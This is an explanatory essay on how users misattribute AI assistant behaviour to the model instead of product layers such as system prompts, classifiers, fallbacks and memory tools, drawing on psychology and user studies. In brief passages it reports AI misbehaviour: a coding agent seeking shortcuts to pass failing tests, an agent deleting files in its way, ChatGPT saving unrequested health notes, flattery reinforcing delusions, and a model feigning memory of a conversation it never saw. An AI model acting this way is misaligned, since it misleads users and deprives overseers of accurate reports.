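# When users credit the AI model with what the product did, and what that does to oversight

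## The parts of an AI assistant and what counts as a misattribution

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a trained model inside a larger product. The model is the network that produces text or actions, and its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds. The company runs a product layer around the model, made up of the screen the user types into, hidden instructions, stored notes about the user, automated filters and servers. All of this shares one name, and many users explain whatever happens by what the assistant wants, feels or has decided.

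A typical complaint appeared on the technology site Android Authority in July 2026. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) described asking Claude for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, even after Grush explained further. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Claude complied without comment. Grush wondered whether Claude had "gotten sick of my pointless questions", and also suspected that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had tightened its safeguards. The cause is unknown. A tendency in the model, a new instruction from the company, or chance in how the model generated the text could each have given Grush the same experience.

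### One message, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant how snake venom lowers blood pressure. Products differ, and companies do not publish every detail, but the question usually passes through steps like the following.

Before the user's question, the product adds a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that the user usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one. Anthropic revises the text from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model. The company publishes one version, used in some chats without web search, and does not publish other versions. A new instruction to be cautious on medical topics could make the nurse's answer more guarded overnight, even though the model's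 weights stayed the same.

The product may then insert memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that even in an earlier version of the feature, users had asked for few of the saved notes. OpenAI has since given more of the work to a background process, which draws on chat history and rewrites the notes over time, according to its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. In one of the announcement's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but names a specific trigger for the user's camera and housing when memory is on. ChatGPT can list sources under a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

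The request then goes through an input check, where a safety classifier, an automated system separate from the model, examines it and can stop it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas its classifiers cover, including biological harm, and notes that beneficial work in the life sciences can also set them off. If the nurse's request sets one off, the model she selected may have written none of what she sees.

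At this point the product can hand the request to a different model, which is called a fallback. Developers who build on Claude can have this happen automatically, and for about an hour afterwards, turns in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those turns have no marker of a handover, because no model declined them, but the data sent to the developer still include the name of the model that answered. Whether the nurse learns of the change depends on what the application displays. She might well conclude that the assistant has lost interest, when she is talking to another model under the same name and neither model's weights have changed.

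The model's weights are used only during generation. In the step-by-step account of a deployed system in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), the model takes in all the assembled text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. A separate rule then picks one token, and the process repeats. This choice usually involves chance, so the same input can lead to a refusal one time and an answer the next. The company also sets how much randomness to allow and how long the model may reason. If the model requests a tool such as web search, outside software runs the search and feeds the result back in. In a coding agent, the harness does this and supplies the model's context, tools and settings. A different search result, or a harness that cuts off part of a file, changes the model's input.

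An output check can interrupt an answer partway through. If the application streams text and has a fallback model, Anthropic's system passes the unfinished text to that second model, which continues from there. A single paragraph on the screen can therefore come from two models.

Last, the application displays the result, and it can make different events look alike. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a stop triggered by a classifier, an error code for input that fails a validation or copyright check, and ordinary text in which the model declines. It also advises developers to write their own messages for refusals. If a developer chose "I'm not comfortable with that" as the message for a classifier's stop, users would see a first-person sentence that no model wrote.

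*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from prompt to answer more finely, into nine layers, one of which is the model's weights.

### Two questions

A misattribution is a mistake about where a behaviour came from. The user names the wrong source, or reads intention into an accident or a design decision. We can find such mistakes by asking which part produced the behaviour, and whether it was an accident or somebody intended it, and if so, who.

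The answers mostly fall into three categories. A behaviour may reflect the model's disposition, a stable tendency, fixed by the weights, to respond to certain inputs in a certain way. It may follow from a decision by the company, or it may be an accident. The user can see the same event in all three cases, as these invented examples show.

| What the user sees | Model's disposition | Company's decision | Accident |
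|---|---|---|---|
| A saved memory changes | The model tends to reword notes when it has a tool for editing them | A background process revises old notes on a schedule | A failed save restores an outdated note |
| The assistant refuses | Training left the model inclined to decline the topic | The company set a classifier to block the topic | A server error appears on screen as a refusal |
| An answer breaks off | The model tends to stop early on long tasks | The company capped the length of answers | The connection drops |

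Real software varies in the same way. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for personal AI agents, some of them companions that can message a user unprompted. They did not run the systems, so their findings concern design. In Miru, program code checks whether the user has been active recently before a message goes out, so an unwanted message means the developer's checks missed a situation. GAIA relies on a written instruction telling the model to stop quietly when something has triggered it by mistake, so an unwanted message means the model did not follow its instructions. A third project, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model writes unless the model outputs a specific marker for silence, so an unwanted message may be what the developer's design intended. A user who receives an unwanted message cannot tell which of these explanations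 applies.

The second question needs care because a company can intend a rule without intending each of its results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company expected this to catch many legitimate users. If a harmless question was blocked at that time, the block followed from the company's decision, and it would be generous to call it the filter's mistake. The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) describes a different case, taken from an online forum, in which Claude would not convert a book of poems to text although the book's US copyright had expired. Another forum member attributed this to a copyright filter whose list nobody had updated. If that commenter is right, the company intended the filter but did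 not intend to block this book.

Users also make the opposite mistake, attributing to the rest of the product something the model did. A user who dismisses an agent's deletion of files as "a bug", when the model tends to delete files that get in its way, has misattributed the behaviour just as much as one who sees spite in a dropped connection. So has a user who blames a filter for an answer that comes from the weights.

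A figure of speech is not necessarily a misattribution. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that a person can say a chatbot has some mental feature without believing it. Grush, for example, asked whether an AI can have a mental breakdown and answered "Probably not, but it sure feels like it," which hardly expresses a settled belief about Claude's state of mind. A joke about a moody assistant becomes a misattribution when the speaker believes that moodiness explains the assistant's behavior, or acts as though it did.

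The two questions can be answered without deciding whether models have minds, because they are about which part caused what. People who believe models have feelings and people who find the idea absurd can agree that a server fault doesn't express feelings, and that a model's weights affect what it does.

### A counterfactual test

An experiment can in principle answer the first question by keeping the weights fixed, changing one part of the product layer, and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the assistant stops refusing a request once a line is removed from the system prompt, that line was part of the cause. If it still refuses after every change of this kind, the weights are the likely source. Outputs vary by chance, so each condition needs many runs.

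Grush's second attempt was a rough version of this. It showed that the assistant does not refuse those prompts every time, but not why. A new conversation removes the earlier exchanges, involves new random choices and may take a different route through the company's servers, and two runs are too few to tell which of these made the difference. The refusal did include reasons, among them discomfort about presenting such claims as fact. That looks more like text the model generated than the result of a classifier blocking the request, though a line in the system prompt could still have encouraged the model to refuse.

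Researchers have come closer to isolating the product's effect by sending the same prompts to a chat app and to the matching API, which leaves out much of the product layer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API, where it also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat app did somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues ran nine benchmarks on seven systems and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gap was on a measure of resistance to siding with the user, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and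 44.2% in the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on personality questionnaires, whose value for language models is uncertain, and reports lower hostility scores through the API.

Differences this large under one model name make it risky to describe a chat app's manner as the model's character. The comparison changes many parts of the product at once, so it does not show which part is responsible. To narrow it down, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated approximations of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy either, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

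A more basic difficulty is that the test assumes fixed weights, and outsiders cannot confirm that a chat app and an API run exactly the same version of a model. Behaviour can also change under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. So for closed products, usually only the company can run the test properly.

If deleting an instruction ends a behaviour, the instruction was part of the cause, but so was the model's tendency to comply, since another model might have ignored the instruction. The complementary experiment changes the model and keeps the product layer fixed. Lin proposes a version for the later stages of training, which would test which behaviours change when developers apply or remove that training while keeping external filters fixed.

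### Two hard cases

A refusal that a company has trained into the weights belongs in two columns of the table. The clearest example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer normally, after discarding any that one of three comparison models treated as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of its responses to these prompts. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The behaviour persisted when people ran the model on their own machines, without DeepSeek's app, so by the counterfactual test it is in the weights.

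The app also has filters, which Lin describes as interrupting or overwriting answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The model still deflects these questions when the filter is removed, and the app may still block the answer if the model is retrained but the filter stays. Since either is enough to prevent an answer, each can seem to have no effect when an experimenter removes it alone. Open weights make it possible to change both, and Lin reports that independent groups have retrained R1 on factual answers, which reduced the political refusals and left its reasoning ability intact.

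As for intention, Lin writes that DeepSeek trained R1 under constraints the state required, while Naseh and colleagues say more cautiously that design choices in training likely shaped the behaviour. On either account, the refusal is both the model's disposition and the company's decision. A user who says "It's only the app's filter" therefore attributes the refusal to the wrong part, and one who says "The model is loyal to Beijing" names the right part but leaves out the company that trained it.

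Memories that a model writes on instruction are harder to attribute to either the model or the product. When a developer gives Claude the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the API automatically adds a system prompt instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress while working. Claude then requests each change to a file, and the developer's application carries it out.

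Responsibility for a saved note depends on what needs explaining. The note's existence traces to Anthropic and the developer, because without the memory tool and its instruction the application would have no notes of this kind to save. The instruction asks for status, progress and thoughts, and the model chooses what to write within those limits, given what the user has said. For instance, Claude usually declines to store sensitive information. This is a disposition of the model, so Anthropic advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to add their own check. If the note later disappears, the application may be responsible, since Anthropic also suggests that developers periodically delete files that have gone unread for a long time. A user could easily mistake that deletion for the model changing its mind.

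People who build such systems themselves sometimes distinguish fairly precisely between what the program does and what the model does. One of the ten companion users Feng and colleagues interviewed had set a timer to wake her agent. After one wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once mentioned in passing, with regret. She knew she had set the timer, but she still found the search moving because "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment." Her distinction matches what the researchers found in the code of twelve projects, where the program creates the occasion to act and the model determines what to do with it. The timer explains why the agent ran that day, but not why it looked up the school. Her claim that the agent "wanted" to do something goes further, and no experiment on the timer or the prompt could confirm it or rule it out.

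## Theories of why people see intention in software

The companion user Feng and colleagues interviewed knew that she had set her agent's timer, but she still explained its search for the school by what it "wanted to do". Philosophers, psychologists and communication researchers were trying to explain this kind of talk long before chatbots became common. Their theories differ on who talks this way, what prompts it, and whether it is a mistake.

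### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that seeing intention in software often isn't a mistake. In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material state. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and we expect it to do whatever best serves those wants.

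Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Nobody who plays against one can trace its circuits during the game, but a player who assumes that it "sees" the threat to its queen and "wants" to save the piece will predict its moves fairly well. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it this way predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations, and there is no further question about whether it really has them.

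Users have a decent reason to talk about what an assistant wants, because doing so often helps them predict what it will do. Someone who expects a coding agent to "try" to make failing tests pass, and so to look for a shortcut when a proper fix is hard, will often predict its behavior better than someone who reasons about token probabilities.

Dennett pointed out that the intentional and design stances work only while a system functions properly, and that a malfunction forces us to switch to a lower stance. When a chess program freezes, for example, the explanation is a fault, not hard thinking. An assistant gives its user few signs of when to make that switch. If a connection drops halfway through an answer, a user who stays in the intentional stance will ask why the assistant chose to stop.

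The intentional stance also leaves open what to apply it to. Companies have goals and act on them, so "Anthropic wants to avoid helping with biological weapons" is an intentional explanation too. If a classifier blocked a nurse's question about snake venom, that explanation is much better than "Claude is nervous today".

### When people see a mind, and which kind

In their 2007 paper *On Seeing Human*, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why the same person treats a thing as humanlike on one occasion and as an object on another. The first is what people know. They know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they use human explanations for unfamiliar things, especially things that look or talk like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which the paper calls effectance motivation. The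 third is the wish for company, so the theory predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in pets and gadgets.

If people attribute minds to erratic things to make sense of them, as the theory of effectance motivation holds, they should see the most intention in an AI assistant when the product misbehaves. In one study from *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz et al., 2010), people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. This was a correlation, and "a mind of its own" is a stock phrase that people use without much thought. But if the pattern carries over to AI assistants, outages and failed saves will prompt the most talk about a model's motives, even though they reveal the least about the model.

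"Seeing a mind" in something can mean thinking that it can feel or thinking that it can plan and control itself. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, also from 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare pairs of characters, among them a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. Most of the differences in the answers fell along two dimensions, experience (feelings such as hunger, fear and pain) and agency (capacities such as planning and self-control). Respondents gave the baby plenty of experience and little agency, while they gave the robot some agency and almost no experience. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing harm, and they were keener to avoid hurting characters in which they saw more experience.

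A user who thinks the assistant decided to delete a memory is crediting it with agency, which can lead to blame. Judgments of intention are central to the path model of blame, a theory of how people assign blame for a harm. If the user thinks the assistant is upset, they are crediting it with experience and may apologise. The wording on the screen could encourage either belief, since "I've decided not to continue" suggests a choice and "I'm not comfortable with that" suggests a feeling.

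### Computers as social actors

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that everyone automatically responds socially to computers and television, "even though they believe it is not reasonable to do so". Unlike the theories described so far, it makes almost no exception for people who know better.

Their best-known evidence is an experiment on politeness. Twenty-two people, all daily computer users and many of them able to program, each used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts, gave a test, marked it, and then praised its own performance. Half the participants then rated the computer on the same machine, and the other half answered the same questions about it on another computer across the room. Those who answered on the same machine gave better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. People also rate another person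 more favorably and more uniformly when that person is the one asking. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire. Afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a computer.

The claim conflicts with the three-factor theory on the effect of expertise. Under that theory, engineers who know about classifiers and fallbacks should see less humanity in an assistant, because they have other ways to explain its behaviour. Reeves and Nass would expect those engineers to respond socially anyway, at least when tired or busy, because overriding the response takes effort. Both could be right, because Epley and colleagues were explaining when people attribute human traits to a thing. Reeves and Nass were explaining how people behave, and they thought people rarely believe that a machine is human.

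Their book also comes close to a theory of how people misread faults. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect a conversation partner to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little. Reeves and Nass think that when a machine breaks these rules, users assume it is inattentive, sarcastic or deliberately unpleasant, just as they would with a person. In one interface project they describe, a bug made an on-screen character vanish. According to the designers, users were disturbed because they felt the character had become angry and walked out. The story is second-hand and includes no numbers, but it is a clear early case of people reading an accident as an intention. Chat users have much the same experience when an answer breaks off.

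Later experiments weakened the theory somewhat. Shechtman and Horowitz had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those who believed this did far more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) ran mock job interviews and found that people did not give a supposed computer interviewer the same social standing as a supposedly human one. Tourangeau (2001) found little support for the theory in experiments with web surveys. The book's title therefore overstates how similarly people treat media and real life. The politeness result can still hold, because it compared one computer with another and requires only a small amount of social treatment.

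### Which source the user has in mind

Reeves and Nass give two reasons to doubt that participants in the politeness experiment were being polite to the programmer rather than the computer. When asked, no participant reported having considered the programmer. This is weak evidence on its own, because they also argue that people cannot report these responses accurately. The stronger reason is that participants who had used two computers assumed that one programmer was behind both, so politeness to the programmer should have raised the ratings on either machine.

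*Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested two accounts of source orientation, meaning which of several possible sources people think they are dealing with. In the first, people treat the computer as a medium, like a telephone, and direct their social behaviour at a person on the other end, while in the second they treat the computer itself as the source and direct that behaviour at the machine.

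In Sundar and Nass's first experiment, all participants had an identical interaction with computers. One group was told that they were dealing with computers, and the other that they were interacting with the programmers who wrote the software. If people already have the programmer in mind, mentioning the programmer should make no difference, but the two groups responded significantly differently. The second experiment replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the groups again differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information.

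The inference is reasonable but a little indirect. Being told that you are interacting with a programmer while you look at a program is strange, and that might have changed people's behaviour even if they had been vaguely thinking of a programmer all along. This is less of a worry because the difference appeared with two kinds of imagined person, though the networker story is odd in the same way. A bigger limitation for AI assistants is that each experiment compared a machine with a person, so neither shows how people choose among a model, a filter and the company that runs both.

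*Human-What Interaction?* (Solomon and Wash, 2014) examines how users respond when they interact with many sources at once. Someone using an internet-connected device is dealing with hardware, an operating system, a browser, network equipment and servers, and also with the engineers who designed them, the companies that own them, other users and advertisers. All of these affect what happens on the screen. Solomon and Wash argue that nobody can engage with all of them at once, so users orient to a few at a time. Their model distinguishes between being aware that a source exists, paying attention to it, and engaging with it.

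The nurse from the earlier example may well know that AI companies filter questions about biology. But when the refusal appears, she is thinking about venom and blood pressure, not the filter. If she does think of it, she can't engage with it, because the only text box on the page is addressed to Claude. Knowing about the filter, thinking of it at the time, and being able to engage with it can each fail independently, so teaching people how the products work may help less than one would hope.

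The design of a chat window makes the assistant the easiest source to credit. Everything appears under one name and in one voice, and neither the company nor its classifier normally appears as a speaker. Reeves and Nass argued that people orient to the nearest source, such as the newsreader rather than whoever wrote the news. They also retell a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who brought her hand puppet Lamb Chop to a US congressional hearing. After the puppet made a statement on television violence, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. Lewis was visibly operating the puppet, whereas users can't see the staff who decide what an assistant may discuss.

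*Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), an early experiment in the same research programme, found that people treat different voices from computers as distinct agents. A natural extrapolation is that people merge several sources into one agent when they all use the same voice, but the experiment did not test this. If it holds, most users will think the model said a first-person refusal that a developer wrote. A notice in a different style and under the company's name should shift some of the credit or blame to the company.

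A redesign of Clippy, the paperclip character that offered help in Microsoft Office, suggests how easily users can treat a character as separate from its maker. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a book by Clifford Nass and Corina Yen, describes a version that blamed Microsoft when its help was no use and encouraged the user to complain to the company. Users liked it much better than the original. The redesign made Microsoft's role more visible, but users warmed to the character for criticizing the company even though it was Microsoft's software too. Naming a second responsible party therefore does not guarantee that users will divide responsibility correctly.

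Whether a user sees software as a person or a thing can also change within a conversation. *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things* (Etzrodt and Engesser, 2021) cites interviews by the communication scholar Andrea Guzman in which people kept switching between "she" and "it" for Apple's voice assistant Siri. Guzman attributed this to shifts in attention, with Siri becoming a thing again when people turned from the voice to the program. It is therefore risky to sort users into those who see a person and those who see a machine.

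Learning how a chatbot was designed can even lead a user to see more intention in it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers told participants how they had designed a chatbot called Day. One participant appreciated the design, and another said that it "doesn't matter at all". After this explanation, a third credited the chatbot with the researchers' choices, concluding that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation".

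Source orientation can also lead users to attribute the model's behavior to the company. After a week of headlines about new safeguards, a user may think of the company first and may blame every disappointing answer on a tightened filter, even when the answer came from the model itself. Reeves and Nass's theory does little to explain this mistake, because it holds that people are always more inclined to treat the machine in front of them as the source. Solomon and Wash's model can account for it, because it allows a user's attention to shift.

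### Folk theories from social media

The closest precedent is social media, where companies' software shaped what people saw through hidden rankings and removals. Researchers use the term "folk theories" for users' informal explanations of how such systems work. These theories can be correct, and many are partly correct.

In a 2015 study of Facebook's News Feed, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 users the posts that the feed had left out. More than half had not known that an algorithm was selecting posts. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and assumed that the friend had chosen to exclude them, when the algorithm had hidden the posts. Many were surprised and angry when they found out. Months later, they were about as satisfied with Facebook as before and felt more in control of it.

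In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West studied people whose posts or accounts had been taken down. The platforms had given many of them little explanation, and they inferred motives, such as the company's political bias or a campaign by other users to report them. Some may have been right, since platforms do act on users' reports and their rules do reflect somebody's judgment. But it is much harder for a user to tell whether bias or a reporting campaign led to a particular removal.

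Social media feeds and chatbots differ in whom users can blame. A news feed has no name and doesn't talk, so Facebook users blamed people they could picture, such as friends, opponents and the company's staff. An assistant introduces itself and says "I". If source orientation works as described, chatbot users should attribute to the assistant the motives that social media users attributed to friends and moderators, and they should mention the company less often. Researchers have since found folk theories among chatbot users, but comparing the two settings would require giving people the same hidden rule with and without an assistant that talks to them.

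### Shorthand or belief

A sceptic could say that these theories take ordinary speech too seriously. Reeves and Nass themselves describe a meeting at which computer specialists spoke of a hopping robot as having a memory, accepting punishment and even having a personality. The specialists found it convenient to talk that way, but none of them thought the robot was a person.

Surveys mostly support the sceptical view that people don't believe chatbots have humanlike minds, at least going by what people say. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, about 66% of participants stressed that chatbots lack humanlike qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. Yet participants also reported a moderate to high liking for casual conversation with chatbots. *Flexibility in Chatbot Identity Perception* (Göldi, 2024) similarly describes users who think of chatbots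 as machines but treat them as social actors.

Many people may not have a settled view to report. Etzrodt and Engesser surveyed 853 students at a German university, and then a second sample of 435 people, about Alexa and the Google Assistant. Most placed the assistants between thing and person, as things with some personal qualities. The more agency and mind people saw in the assistant, the further they placed it from a mere thing. Natale, who studies the media history of AI, argues that people can talk to voice assistants without ever having to decide whether they are talking to a machine or a person. Van der Goot and Etzrodt (2023) take up this uncertainty in *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research*, which contrasts the idea that people respond to machines as if the machines were human with the idea that machines prompt people to reflect on what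 counts as human.

However, a person who denies that chatbots have feelings can still wrongly believe that one "decided to stop" when the server crashed. Dennett's defence of the intentional stance does not cover this case. The stance may predict nine of an assistant's replies out of ten and still give the wrong cause for the tenth, because something other than the model produced it. A good record of prediction is therefore a reason to use the stance on the model's ordinary output and to be careful when the output becomes unusual.

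To distinguish shorthand from belief, researchers would have to look at what people expect to happen next. Politeness isn't enough evidence of belief, since Reeves and Nass found it in people who firmly denied meaning it. Suppose a user says the assistant refused because it was fed up with her. She could leave the conversation untouched overnight, with nothing in the product changed, and send the identical message in the morning. A person might have got over a bad mood by then, but a filter with the same rules would block the message again, and the model would receive the same text as before, so any improvement should be due to chance. If she bets money that the assistant will be in a better mood, she believes what she said, but if she bets on another refusal, she was probably speaking loosely. A researcher could then tell her the true cause and see whether her next bet changes.

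The same method applies to a user who dismisses an agent's deletion of files as "just a bug" in the app. That user should expect the deletions to stop when the same model runs in a different company's harness.

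## Interviews and chat records on memory, errors and manipulation

Researchers who study real users mostly ask them to explain an assistant's behaviour, and often cannot check whether the explanation is right. The interview studies are small, with 12 to 36 participants each, and rely on self-reports. Chat records show some of what the product did, but not what the user thought about it. This section starts with memory because researchers have studied it with both methods, although not with the same people.

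### What users think memory is

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them students, about how assistants remember, with ChatGPT as the main example. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input.

Participants' explanations of memory fell into four groups. Some believed an assistant remembers only within one conversation. That is true of a chatbot without a memory store, but not of ChatGPT with memory switched on. Others thought the assistant remembered them because their chats had become training data. A company may well train on users' chats, but training is separate from saving a note, and deleting the note does not undo it. Participants with some technical background tended to describe memory as something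 the model does. One called it the model's "own summary of the input", and another pictured the model working out which points it needed to keep and storing them separately. Many participants said they did not know, and one of them, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

These beliefs would lead to different mistakes. When an old detail turns up in a new conversation, a user who thinks that memory ends with each conversation has no good explanation for it. A user who thinks that chats retrain the model will take it as a sign that the model itself has changed, when the product has only added a line of text to the model's input.

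People also use "memory" for things other than saved notes. One participant complained that the assistant "seemed to always remember my first requirement" and kept rewriting code to fit it. The product normally resends the conversation's earlier messages to the model with each new one, so the old requirement was probably still in the input, and the model gave it too much weight. The participant started a new conversation, which is the right remedy; deleting saved notes would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants mixed up different kinds of memory.

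Even users with a sound theory could not see enough of the product to apply it. One pointed out that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memories it was using. Another could delete notes on the screen but doubted that the company deleted them from its database. The paper includes no count of the participants who held each view, so we can't tell which of these theories is most common.

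### What the memory log records

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined notes that ChatGPT had saved. Eighty regular users requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the right of access in EU data protection law and donated their chat histories to the researchers.

At the time, ChatGPT saved notes through a tool called "bio". The model sent the note in a message to the tool, which returned the line "model set context updated". The researchers searched the histories for that line and traced each match back to the model's message and the user's message just before it. This gave them 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 donors.

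The researchers then searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget". Only 84 notes, about 4%, followed an explicit request, and the paper describes the other 96% as created "unilaterally" by the system. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, and the trigger words listed in the paper are English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed every request from those users, and they asked about as often as the English speakers, the true share would only roughly double.

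According to the log, the model wrote the notes, so the participants who described memory as the model's own summary were fairly close to the truth. But OpenAI gave the model the tool and the rules for using it, so the model did not decide on its own what to remember. Under the rules in a publicly circulated copy of GPT-5's system prompt, which the paper cites, the model should save information that will be useful in later conversations. It should not save trivial or short-lived facts or, unless the user asks, sensitive ones such as religion or health. OpenAI also says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details on its own initiative.

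An unrequested note about a user's hobbies could therefore result from the model's own tendencies, the company's instruction, or both, as with the developers' memory tool described earlier. Researchers can't tell which from donated logs, because each log records one run under one set of rules.

Notes that seem to break the rules are better evidence about the model. The researchers had GPT-4o label the notes, and it found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them. Much of this was probably within OpenAI's rules, since a name counts as personal data. But 7% of the notes contained data that the law specially protects, most often about health, and 35% of participants had at least one note about their health. An instruction not to save such data cannot explain why ChatGPT saved it. More likely, the model applied the rule loosely, and if so, a user who blames "the app" for the note puts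 too little blame on the model. Still, some of these users may have asked for the note, and the rules may have been different when the model wrote it. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on average 74% of the time.

Most of the notes were accurate. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier notes, though the paper reports this figure as the share of notes directly grounded in what users said. When the researchers compared notes only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap was 47%. Including earlier notes is generous, because the model wrote those too, and a mistake in one could count as support for the next.

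In a further check, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. It misjudged some of the last group because it could not see files that users had uploaded, but other notes did go beyond the evidence. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That user could reasonably object that they never said so, and the cause would be the note the model wrote, not a storage fault.

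There is much less evidence on edits. The tool could also change and delete notes, but the study treats all these actions as memory updates and does not report how often ChatGPT rewrote an existing note, or what prompted it to. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about such rewrites. One feared that updates would end up "covering previous things". Another wanted ChatGPT to say which memory it had replaced, and a third wanted a warning and the chance to refuse the change.

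Tracing an edit has probably become harder since OpenAI gave more of the work to a background process. The researchers could trace each note to a message in a conversation, but a process that runs between conversations may leave no such message. A user who finds a note altered has little evidence of the cause, and "it changed its mind about me" may seem as plausible as any other explanation.

### Users who expect the assistant to remember

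Chat logs are most useful when researchers know exactly what the product could do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot's source code is public. It sent OpenAI's models only the messages from the current conversation and a few settings. It had no accounts, memory store or web access and could not run code, so users who assumed it had any of these features were mistaken.

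The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that included Python code and used language models to pick out likely cases. After checking these by hand and removing duplicates, they had 754 conversations. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. The researchers call these "potential" misconceptions because a user may have been testing the chatbot.

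In eight conversations, the user expected the chatbot to remember an earlier session. One user wanted to finish code that "you and i were working on earlier" and pasted in a script. When the chatbot described the script in general terms, the user objected, "no, i gave you the script already". The chatbot may have seemed forgetful or obtuse, but the model had never received the earlier conversation. Another user said that a laptop had died during a discussion of physics. The model replied as if it remembered the discussion, asking, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" This confirmed the user's existing false belief that the model could remember it.

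Five users tried to reset the conversation, usually by typing "clear". They thought they were operating the product, but the chatbot had no such command, so the model received the word as an ordinary message and replied to it. Both counts are minimums, because the automated search probably missed some cases and the researchers left out users who pasted in the old conversation they were referring to.

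An assistant's forgetting can be painful for people who confide in it. For the master's thesis *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and the character-chat service Character.AI. They often experienced forgetting as a loss of continuity and recognition, especially when the assistant forgot something that mattered to them. Danisan calls these moments "interactional ruptures" and stresses that they depend on how the user interprets the lapse. Participants did much of the work of restoring the conversation.

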